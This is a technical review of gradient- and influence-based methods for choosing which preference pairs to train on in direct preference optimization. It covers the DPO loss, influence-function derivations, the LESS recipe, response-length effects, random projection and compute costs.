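# Gradient and influence-based selection of preference pairs for direct preference optimization

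## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the selection problem

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and DPO raises the model's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers apply DPO late in training, once the model can follow instructions, and they often have far more pairs than they want to use. Several research groups have therefore built methods that estimate how much each pair would help the model towards a particular goal and keep only the pairs with the best estimates. Many of these methods use gradients, which determine the direction in which a training step on an example moves the model's parameters.

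UltraFeedback, a dataset common in this research, has 63,967 prompts and 255,864 responses, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). Four language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers. In the usual paired version, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes it, the top-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. The rejected response is therefore much worse than the chosen one in some pairs and nearly as good in others. Newer pools are larger. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists about 260,000 prompts for the DPO stage of its Instruct model.

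Suppose a developer with a pool like that wants a model that is better at mathematics, or at refusing dangerous requests. The developer has to choose which pairs to train on, because using all of them can make the model worse. In the *Olmo 3* experiments, scores on AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either had no effect or lowered them. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not yet levelled off at that point. Matching the topic of the pairs to the target was also unreliable, since a larger share of coding prompts lowered the coding scores. The Olmo team wrote nine candidate mixtures by hand and chose among them by experiment.

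### From supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss

DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on one good response per prompt. The SFT loss for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the response. Training raises this probability without comparing the response to a worse one. Much of the evidence on data selection comes from SFT and applies to DPO only by analogy.

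Before DPO, the standard way to learn from comparisons began with training a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score $r(x, y)$. Developers fit it to preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model after SFT. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this procedure keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

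Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. The language model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: its probability for a response is the reference model's probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the language model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Solving for the reward then gives

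$$r(x, y) = \beta \left[ \log \rho(y) + \log Z(x) \right].$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of reach, but $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the margin:

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) \right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The margin is how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by $\beta$; many papers call it the implicit reward margin. The DPO loss for the pair is

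$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m).$$

At the first training step, the model and the reference model are usually identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. The loss is 0.313 at a margin of 1 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. A pair with a margin of −2, where the implicit reward favors the rejected response, has a loss of 2.127. The loss curve flattens quickly as the margin grows, so further training on a pair with a large positive margin can reduce its loss only slightly.

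These small margins correspond to large changes in the odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use, a margin of 1 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the reference model. In responses of a few hundred words, a small change in the probability of each word is enough to produce this factor.

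The DPO loss can fall without the chosen response becoming more likely, because the margin also grows when both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more. More generally, a falling loss does not guarantee progress on the developer's goal. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, raise this concern about models tuned to one user's style, where the loss can keep falling while the text gets worse for that user. They propose choosing pairs whose updates point towards the stated goal.

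Many developers do not train all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains only a correction to some of them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. A gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, so LoRA also makes it much closer to practical to store one gradient per preference pair.

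### Pool, validation set and budget

*Data-DPO* (2026), which selects data for SFT despite its title, states the general problem. The goal is to find a subset of the training set, within a fixed budget $K$, such that a model trained on it performs close to, or better than, a model trained on the whole set. Targeted selection adds a validation set of held-out examples that define the target, which for DPO are typically also preference pairs. A training pair scores well if training on it should lower the loss on the validation pairs. The developer then takes the best-scoring pairs up to the budget and retrains on them from the same starting model.

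The selection now depends on the validation set. If the chosen answers in a set of mathematics comparisons also happen to be the long ones, the scores will favour pairs that teach longer answers as well as pairs that teach mathematics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a fully reliable validation set is hard to get for preferences, because annotators use their own judgement to decide which answer is better. They also warn that scores can overfit to the particular pairs in the set. The set requires holding out preference data, and their main experiments reserve 20% of UltraFeedback for it, roughly 12,000 pairs.

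A low validation loss after retraining is weak evidence that a selection method works, because the method chose its pairs to lower that loss. The final evaluation needs other data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, reserves a tenth of its UltraFeedback examples for final evaluation and uses none of them to train the model or choose among its saved versions. Many studies also switch to win rate for the final evaluation, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge (often GPT-4) prefers the trained model's answer to that of a stated opponent. A method can then lower the validation loss and still have a poor win rate.

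### Leave-one-out retraining

For a single pair there is an obvious experiment. Train the model on the whole pool $D$, train it again without the pair $d$, and compare the two validation losses:

$$\text{effect}(d) = L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{D \setminus d}) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{D})$$

A positive value means the pair helped. This procedure is leave-one-out retraining, and influence scores are meant to estimate its result. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked the same counterfactual question about machine learning models in general and called retraining for each removed example "prohibitively slow".

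As Zhang and colleagues point out, leave-one-out valuation of a pool of $N$ pairs needs $N + 1$ training runs, one with everything and one for each omission. For 60,000 pairs at an hour a run, that is nearly seven years of computing. The runs would also have to be very repeatable, because removing one pair in 60,000 may well change the validation loss less than changing the random seed does. Valuing groups of pairs requires fewer runs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* divides UltraFeedback into nine sources and values each source, but this doesn't show which pairs within a source matter. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, approximate the effect of removing a single example without retraining. They should track leave-one-out results well in convex models such as regularized logistic regression, but *If Influence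 Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) examines why they differ from those results in neural networks.

Even exact leave-one-out values would not determine which subset to keep. If the pool holds two nearly identical pairs, removing either one changes almost nothing because the other remains, so both get a value near zero even if what they have in common is important. Leave-one-out values also measure the effect of removing one pair, whereas keeping the best 10% of a pool means removing 90% of it at once. Ranking pairs by their individual scores and taking the top $K$ treats these effects as additive. Testing whether they roughly are requires training on the chosen subset.

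### Scores that ignore the target

Much work on selecting preference data uses scores that involve no target. Some researchers keep the pairs whose two responses are far apart in a judge's ratings, such as the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback. Others measure the gap with a reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects difficult pairs, which have a small implicit reward margin, and trains on 10% of the data. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, instead favour pairs with large margins, according to both a reward model and a small DPO-trained model. They note that researchers still disagree on whether hard pairs help or hinder training.

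Each of these scores rates a pair the same way whether the developer wants to improve mathematics or politeness. That may be harmless where the main problem is wrong labels, since a mislabelled pair is bad for almost any target. But a fixed rating also ignores which model will train on the data, and that can matter. In the DPO experiments of Zhang and colleagues, filtering by GPT-4 score gave Llama-3.1-8B an AlpacaEval win rate of 81.1% against the model before DPO, compared with 75.9% for a random subset of the same size. The same kind of filter gave Qwen3-8B 63.8%, compared with 64.1% for random selection. These scores are an alternative to gradient-based methods and need far less compute.

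### Why a random subset is the minimum test

Selecting pairs at random takes even less compute. The random baseline is a model trained the same way on a random subset of the same size. It separates the effect of which pairs are selected from the effect of training on fewer pairs. With a fixed number of passes over the data, fewer pairs mean fewer training steps, and the *Olmo 3* curves suggest that stopping sooner can raise some scores by itself. Because the random baseline matches the selected subset in size and training length, any remaining gap in scores, beyond chance, comes from which pairs the method picked.

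*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested data selection for SFT. The researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples for the structure of their reasoning and trained a model on the top 15,607. It averaged 69.5, the same as with the full set. This is weak evidence that the scores helped, because 15,607 examples drawn at random reached 69.0, about a third of a standard deviation lower, and the researchers had predicted a gap of more than 2 points. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), also on fine-tuning rather than DPO, found much the same pattern with five difficulty scores. Half the data did about as well as all of it, and random selection was often the best method.

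Beating the full dataset is a separate claim, and results from Deng and colleagues under DPO show that either claim can hold without the other. The table gives win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge for the summaries.

| Test and selected subset | Random subset | Selected subset | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries; 2,000 pairs with a reward-model margin near zero | 46.50 | 42.00 | 36.75 |
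| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length; 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with very similar responses | 12.33 | 13.93 | 17.32 |

In the first row, the selected subset outperforms the full data but does worse than a random subset. A paper that left out the random column could make this selection rule look successful. In the second row, the rule picks better pairs than chance, but a developer with enough compute to train on the full data would get a better result by doing so. Random selection can itself do better or worse than the full data. In the same study, 2,000 random pairs narrowly outperformed all of UltraFeedback on AlpacaEval (82.86% against 80.99%) but did clearly worse than the full data on Anthropic's dialogue dataset (84.25% against 92.00%).

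A single random subset can also perform well by chance. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), which studies instruction tuning, draws three random subsets, trains a model on each and averages the results, at budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples. Random selection often lost to targeted methods at the small budgets and was competitive on one of the tasks, a coding test, at the larger ones. Some narrowing of the gap between methods is inevitable as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because the subsets overlap more. Two subsets that each hold 90% of the pairs share at least 80% of the pool, so even a very good selection score can make little difference.

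## What theory says about the influence of one preference pair

The influence-function estimate of a preference pair's leave-one-out effect reduces to a short formula. The derivation uses the gradient of the DPO loss on that pair and a first-order approximation of how removing the pair from the pool changes the trained model.

### The gradient of one pair

The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, so it depends on the model's parameters only through the margin $m$. By the chain rule, its gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, which is $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, times the gradient of the margin. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the log-probability of the chosen response, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. The frozen reference model drops out, so the gradient of the margin is $\beta (g_w - g_l)$. Together:

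$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta \, (1 - \sigma(m)) \, (g_w - g_l)$$

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which widens the margin. The pair's difference vector, $g_w - g_l$, determines the direction of the step. What the two responses share tends to cancel in the subtraction, so nearly identical responses give a short difference vector and a small step.

The factor $1 - \sigma(m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate if training omits this weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of DPO in which the difference vectors never change, so each pair keeps moving the parameters along its own difference vector, by smaller amounts as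 its margin grows. Before the first step every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5, so scores computed then contain no information about which pairs will be hard for the model.

### From leave-one-out retraining to a dot product

The derivation that Koh and Liang give starts from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average training loss $R$. Suppose the loss on pair $d$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and the minimum moves by $\Delta\theta$. At the new minimum the gradient of $R + \epsilon \ell(d)$ is zero. Expanding that gradient around $\hat\theta$ and keeping first-order terms gives

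$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H \Delta\theta + \epsilon \nabla \ell(d),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum, so $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(d)$. Removing one pair out of $N$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$. Multiplying the resulting change in the parameters by the validation gradient gives the estimated change in validation loss:

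$$\text{effect}(d) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(d)$$

A positive value means the pair is helpful, as with exact leave-one-out values. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, so their values have the opposite sign. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every pair, so it does not affect the ranking.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. In directions where the training loss is nearly flat, those examples constrain the model only weakly, so an example that pushes in such a direction moves the trained model further. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is infeasible for a language model, and the approximations have their own drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix, a common simplification that assumes the loss curves equally in every direction. The influence then reduces to gradient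 similarity, the dot product $\nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(d)$.

A first-order expansion of one training step gives the same dot product without requiring the model to be at a minimum. One step of plain gradient descent on pair $d$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(d)$. To first order, this lowers the validation loss by $\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(d)$. *LESSER* (2026), which selects data for both SFT and reinforcement learning, uses this expansion. The expansion describes the effect of one step on the current model, whereas the influence function describes a finished run with one example missing. A high dot product is therefore weaker evidence about retraining than one might assume from the shared formula.

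Dropping the Hessian can also change which examples look helpful. Koh and Liang tested this on logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, although many of the same-label images were actually harmful. The error is unusually large because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. Language-model gradients have entries of both signs, so dropping the Hessian may do less damage there.

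### The influence formula for DPO

Substituting the DPO gradient for both the training pair and the validation pairs makes the two minus signs cancel. The result, which Zhang and colleagues state for DPO, is

$$\text{score}(d) = \beta^2 (1 - \sigma(m)) \; v \cdot (g_w - g_l)$$

$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - \sigma(m_i)) \, (g_w^{(i)} - g_l^{(i)})$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ validation pairs. The factor $\beta^2$ scales every score alike. The weight $1 - \sigma(m)$ favours training pairs that the model still gets wrong. The dot product is large when the pair's difference vector is long and points the same way as $v$, the direction that would widen the margins of the validation pairs.

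Each validation pair also has a weight, which makes wrong labels in the validation set harmful. Suppose the model orders most pairs correctly, with margins around 2. A validation pair with swapped labels then has a margin around −2 and a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a correctly labeled pair. If the difference vectors have equal length, one mislabeled pair affects $v$ as much as seven correctly labeled ones.

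A small example shows how the factors trade off. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the model has only two parameters, and the validation set is a single pair with difference vector (3, 4) and margin 0. Then $v$ is (1.5, 2).

| Training pair | Difference vector | Margin | Weight | Score | Cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 1 |
| B | (3, 4) | −2 | 0.881 | 0.110 | 1 |
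| C | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| A with its labels swapped | (−6, −8) | 0 | 0.500 | −0.125 | −1 |

Pair A's score is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times (1.5 \times 6 + 2 \times 8) = 0.125$. Pair B has a higher weight because the model currently prefers its rejected response, but its difference vector is half as long, so its score is slightly lower. Pair C's difference vector is at right angles to the target, so it scores zero. That zero depends on treating the Hessian as the identity matrix. If the training loss curved four times as sharply along the first axis as along the second, the Hessian correction would divide the first coordinate's contribution by four, and C would score 0.0225.

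Swapping A's labels reverses the sign of its score without changing the size, but only because A's margin is 0. Swapping B's labels changes its margin to +2 and lowers its weight to 0.119, so its score is −0.015 rather than the −0.110 that a sign reversal alone would give. A wrong label can do little further harm if the model already fits it.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. This cancels every positive factor in front of the training pair's difference vector, including the pair's weight, which is why A and B tie. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't reflect how wrong the model is about a pair or how strongly the two responses contrast, even though both affect DPO training. There is still a case for using it, because outliers can dominate the trained model. Koh and Liang note this for logistic regression, where examples with high loss have more influence,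 and the DPO loss has the same logistic form. Whether cosine similarity is an improvement depends on whether gradient lengths are informative, and in practice they depend heavily on response lengths.

### The LESS recipe, and what pairs change

The usual way of turning gradient similarity into a selected dataset comes from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, who developed it for SFT. They built on TracIn, an earlier method that adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints, meaning saved versions of a model during training. Their pool had about 270,000 instruction examples. The validation sets were tiny, from 9 examples for TyDi QA (questions in several languages) to 285 for MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). The procedure has four steps:

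1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (full passes), and save a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every validation example and, for every pool example, the update that the Adam optimizer would make. A random projection shrinks these vectors for storage.
3. Take the cosine between the pool example's update and the average validation gradient, multiply it by that epoch's average learning rate, and add up the results.
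4. Train the final model on the top-scoring 5%.

In symbols, with $\theta_i$ the checkpoint after epoch $i$, $\bar\eta_i$ the learning rate and $\Gamma$ the Adam update:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\left( \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_i), \, \Gamma(d, \theta_i) \right)$$

If the target consists of several subtasks, each one gets its own average gradient, and an example keeps its highest score across subtasks. This prevents opposing gradients from cancelling out.

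The warm-up run provides substitute checkpoints for scoring. Ideally, the checkpoints would come from training on the selected data, but the data can't be selected until scoring is done. Adam adds to the problem because its step depends on earlier gradients in the run. It divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so its step usually points in a different direction from the plain gradient.

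Xia and colleagues tested several of these choices when selecting data for SFT of LLaMA-2-7B, averaging scores over MMLU, TyDi QA and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks). Random selection averaged 46.0. Gradients from the base model, with no warm-up, gave 46.2, too small a gain to justify the computation. One warm-up checkpoint gave 47.8 and four gave 49.3. The Adam adjustment had a smaller effect. With a warm-up on the whole pool, it gave 50.5 and plain gradients gave 49.7, though plain gradients were marginally ahead on TyDi QA.

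For preference pairs, every step has to use the DPO loss, including the warm-up training. The reference model must also stay fixed as it was before the warm-up. Resetting it to each new checkpoint would return every margin to 0 and every weight to 0.5, erasing the information gained in the warm-up about each pair's difficulty.

The Adam adjustment needs more care with preference pairs. At the usual setting, nine-tenths of Adam's averaged gradient comes from earlier steps. A pair with a large positive margin has almost no gradient of its own, so its Adam update is mostly momentum from the warm-up. Cosine similarity then rescales that update to unit length, so the formula gives nearly the same score to every pair the model has already learned. That score could be high if the warm-up was moving the model towards the target. Plain gradients with a dot product avoid this problem because a learned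 pair scores close to 0.

### Response length

Length distorts gradient similarity in opposite directions in SFT and DPO. The SFT loss in *LESS* is an average over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response. Gradients of different tokens partly cancel in the average, so long responses have smaller gradients and a dot product favours short ones. Xia and colleagues compared the two scores. The table gives their benchmark results, with the average length of the selected examples in tokens in parentheses.

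| Target | Random subset | Top 5% by dot product | Top 5% by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDi QA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product did worse than random selection on two of the three targets, which is a problem for the theory because the dot product is the score it derives. Xia and colleagues argue that this happens because whole sequences are scored, although only some tokens in a response help the target. Scoring each token separately would take too much computation.

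DPO sums a response's token log-probabilities without averaging, so the response's gradient is also a sum over tokens and tends to grow with length. Selecting pairs by dot product therefore favours those with long responses. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, show that length enters both the margin and the gradient. They argue that pairs with a long chosen response get inflated margins and so contribute more to training. The gradient formula supports only part of this argument. A longer chosen response lengthens the difference vector, but an inflated margin lowers the pair's weight. At the start of training all the weights are equal, so only the first effect is present. Later, the second works against it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also concludes that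 DPO is more sensitive to pairs whose responses differ greatly in length.

Cosine similarity doesn't fully remove the effect of response length for pairs, because it normalizes after the subtraction. Suppose the average token gradient is (1, 0) in the chosen response and (0, 1) in the rejected one, and the validation direction is (1, 0). With 50 chosen tokens and 500 rejected ones, the difference vector is (50, −500) and the cosine is 0.10. With the lengths reversed, the cosine is 0.995. The longer response largely determines the direction of the difference vector, and therefore the pair's ranking. Averaging over each response's tokens before subtracting gives (1, −1) and a cosine of 0.71 in both cases.

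Some developers build that averaging into the training loss. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO with the mean log-ratio per token and a $\beta$ of 5. This multiplies each token's log-ratio by 0.1 in a 50-token response, the same as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 0.01 in a 500-token response. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) notes this reduction in the effective $\beta$ and reports that adding length normalization to its own variant of DPO clearly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. Lu and colleagues avoid the reduction by multiplying the averages by the mean length of the two responses. They prefer another fix, sampling as many tokens from the longer response as there are in the shorter one, and report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

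These experiments changed the training loss but did not test data selection. The safest reading is that the loss used to score pairs for selection should match the training loss. Scores from an averaged loss estimate a pair's effect on training with that loss, and the same pair may have a different effect when the developer trains with the usual summed loss.

### How far the approximations hold

Both derivations keep only first-order terms, so they are reliable when the model changes little. Cai and colleagues quantify this for DPO in a simplified model, comparing two sources of rejected responses by the task reward that the trained model earns. In their bound, the predicted advantage of the better source grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates over the run, while the error term grows with the square of that sum. A short enough run will therefore follow the first-order prediction,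 but a run long enough to be useful may not. Xia and colleagues found that using several checkpoints helped, and they infer that gradients change substantially early in instruction tuning, which is when a single-checkpoint score would be most out of date.

The influence function also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the training loss. DPO runs usually stop well before a minimum, and one may not exist, because the loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* divides the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts, three of which account for most of it. First, retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the estimate describes a small move from the trained ones. Second, the damping term that researchers add to make the Hessian invertible keeps the parameters near their trained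 values. Third, when training was unfinished, retraining without an example also trains the model further on all the others. The other two parts, errors from linearization and from solving for $H^{-1}$, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks tested.

On that account, influence functions estimate fairly well what happens when an example's effect is removed and the model's other predictions stay roughly the same. This is useful for finding mislabelled pairs, but a developer who selects a subset and retrains from the SFT model needs to predict the result of that retraining, which is a different quantity. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a small convolutional network that had not converged. But they removed each example and continued training from the existing parameters, so their test did not include the effect of restarting training.

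The validation set also has to represent the target in the features that gradients pick up. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested what those features are for SFT examples. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true/false, lettered options and JSON, and compared the gradients across eight models. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in different types of format had a cosine similarity near 0. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the data that *LESS* had selected for MMLU as in the pool.

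This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Xia and colleagues that their method selects examples for the reasoning they require rather than their surface form. The method can still be useful, because examples in the right format often do raise benchmark scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The problem might be smaller for preference pairs, because a format that both responses share should partly cancel in the difference vector. If the chosen and rejected responses differ in format, however, the subtraction would make format more prominent. Kim and colleagues measured only SFT gradients, so there is no direct evidence for either possibility.

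The assumption that effects add up fails for duplicates here too, since both copies get the same high score, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-parameter example, suppose the pool contains a second copy of pair A and training has raised A's margin from 0 to 2. If the difference vectors stay fixed, as in Cai and colleagues' model, the validation pair's margin rises to 1 and pair B's rises from −2 to −1. The copy of A now scores 0.016, down from 0.125, while B scores 0.049, so B is the better choice. A ranking computed once at the start would still select both copies of A before B.

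Examples can also interact in ways that are less obvious than duplication. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), which analyses removing data from regression models, describes examples that have little effect individually but a large effect together, and others whose effect appears only after other examples are removed. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that picking examples greedily by individual influence can fail to find the most influential set, because effects within a set can amplify or cancel each other.

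The best evidence for adding scores comes from Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples, and retrained. The summed influence of a group usually underestimated the real effect, often by a lot. But the rank correlation between the two was 0.89 to 0.99, and selection needs only the ranking. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples and warned that the correlation need not hold in general. Their models were convex, and they removed at most a quarter of the data, whereas the *LESS* recipe discards 95% of the pool.

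## How the scores are computed and what they cost

To score a pool of preference pairs, a developer backpropagates each pair separately and keeps only the gradient with respect to the LoRA weights. The developer then shrinks this gradient with a random projection, stores it, and compares it with the validation gradient. If the method uses a curvature correction, the developer applies it to the validation gradient before the comparison. Backpropagation takes most of the computing time, so it largely determines whether selection is worthwhile.

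### One gradient per pair

Ordinary training also backpropagates every pair, but it sums the gradients in each batch because the optimizer needs only the total. Scoring needs each pair's gradient separately, so the usual software processes pairs one at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Computing the DPO margin for a pair requires running both the model and the reference model on the prompt with each of the two responses.

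By a common estimate, a forward pass costs 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token, and a backward pass costs 4. Half of the backward cost carries the error signal down through the layers, and the other half computes the gradients of the weights. LoRA removes nearly all of the second half, because frozen weights need no gradient, but the signal still has to pass through every layer. LoRA therefore cuts the cost only from 6 FLOPs to about 4, even though it makes the gradient itself far smaller. With $N$ pairs in the pool, $n$ validation pairs, $C$ checkpoints, $P$ model parameters and $t$ tokens per pair, the total is about

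$$4 \, C \, (N + n) \, t \, P.$$

Validation pairs cost as much as pool pairs. A validation set of 12,000 adds a fifth to the cost of scoring 60,000.

*LESSER* reports that processing 10,000 SFT examples with one checkpoint of LLaMA-2-7B took 2,563 seconds on one A100 GPU. At that speed, 60,000 preference pairs, or 120,000 responses of similar length, would take about 8.5 hours per checkpoint and 34 hours for four checkpoints. The time depends heavily on the implementation, since Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours for 5,000 pairs with a model of only one billion parameters.

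### Random projection and storage

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model with about 1.2 million LoRA weights. At 4 bytes per weight, one gradient takes 4.8 MB, and 60,000 gradients take 288 GB. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used LoRA gradients with 42 million entries. Each takes 160 MB, so 60,000 of them would take 9.6 TB.

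Random projection shortens each gradient $g$ to $d$ numbers by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $\Pi$ whose entries are random choices of +1 and −1:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \, \Pi^\top g$$

The dot product of two projected gradients of length $d$ is an average of $d$ noisy estimates of the original dot product, each correct on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the standard error of the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, regardless of the original gradients' length. This is 0.011 for $d = 8{,}192$ and 0.031 for $d = 1{,}024$. Two pairs whose cosines with the validation gradient differ by 0.005 may therefore swap places in the ranking, but this affects the selection only near the cut-off. Xia and colleagues tried projected lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 for SFT selection. Every length beat random selection, and longer projections generally gave better results.

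The developer has to use the same projection matrix for the pool and the validation set. For 1.2 million weights and 8,192 outputs, the matrix has nearly 10 billion entries, so developers usually generate it piece by piece rather than hold it in memory. Projection also takes about 15% of the compute for LESS scoring with 134 million LoRA weights, by the FLOP formula in *LESSER*. Min and colleagues use a less demanding compression. They shuffle the entries of the gradient, multiply them by one random vector and add them up in equal-sized bins, which leaves about 65,000 numbers, or 256 KB.

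The gradients of 60,000 pairs take about 2 GB per checkpoint when each is projected to 8,192 four-byte numbers. The table shows the resources Xia and colleagues used for each step on one A100, with 270,000 SFT examples and four checkpoints. The warm-up time comes from *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024).

| Step | Cost grows with | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up training | warm-up examples × epochs × model size | 6 hours | – |
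| Gradients and projection | pool size × checkpoints × model size | 48 hours | 17.7 GB |
| Comparison with validation gradients | pool size × validation size × projected length | under 1 minute | – |

*LearnAlign* (2025), which selects data for reinforcement learning, reports a similar imbalance, with 12.7 seconds for the comparison and over 4 hours for the gradients. The comparison takes even less compute if the validation gradients are averaged first, because each pool pair then needs only one dot product per checkpoint. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps a separate score for every combination of training and validation example, so that a later step can choose examples as a set. For 60,000 training pairs and 12,000 validation pairs, that is 720 million scores, or 2.9 GB.

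A developer with a single fixed target does not need to store the pairs' gradients. They can compute the validation gradient first, then take its dot product with each pair's gradient and discard that pair's gradient immediately. Storing the projected gradients is useful when the developer may later score the same pairs against other targets. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters, instead kept compressed gradients for hundreds of target examples in memory and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. At that size, reading full gradients from disk would have been slower than recomputing them.

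### Four treatments of curvature

Let $u$ be the validation gradient and $\lambda$ the damping term, which goes on the Hessian's diagonal. The influence score of pair $d$ is then

$$\text{score}(d) = s^\top \nabla \ell(d), \qquad s = (H + \lambda I)^{-1} u.$$

The corrected gradient $s$ doesn't depend on $d$, so one solution serves the entire pool. For DPO, with $\delta = g_w - g_l$ as the difference vector, the Hessian of the loss on one pair is

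$$\nabla^2 \ell = \beta^2 \sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m)) \, \delta \delta^\top - (1 - \sigma(m)) \, \nabla^2 m.$$

The first term never has negative curvature, but the second can. Dropping the second leaves the Gauss–Newton approximation, which is easier to invert.

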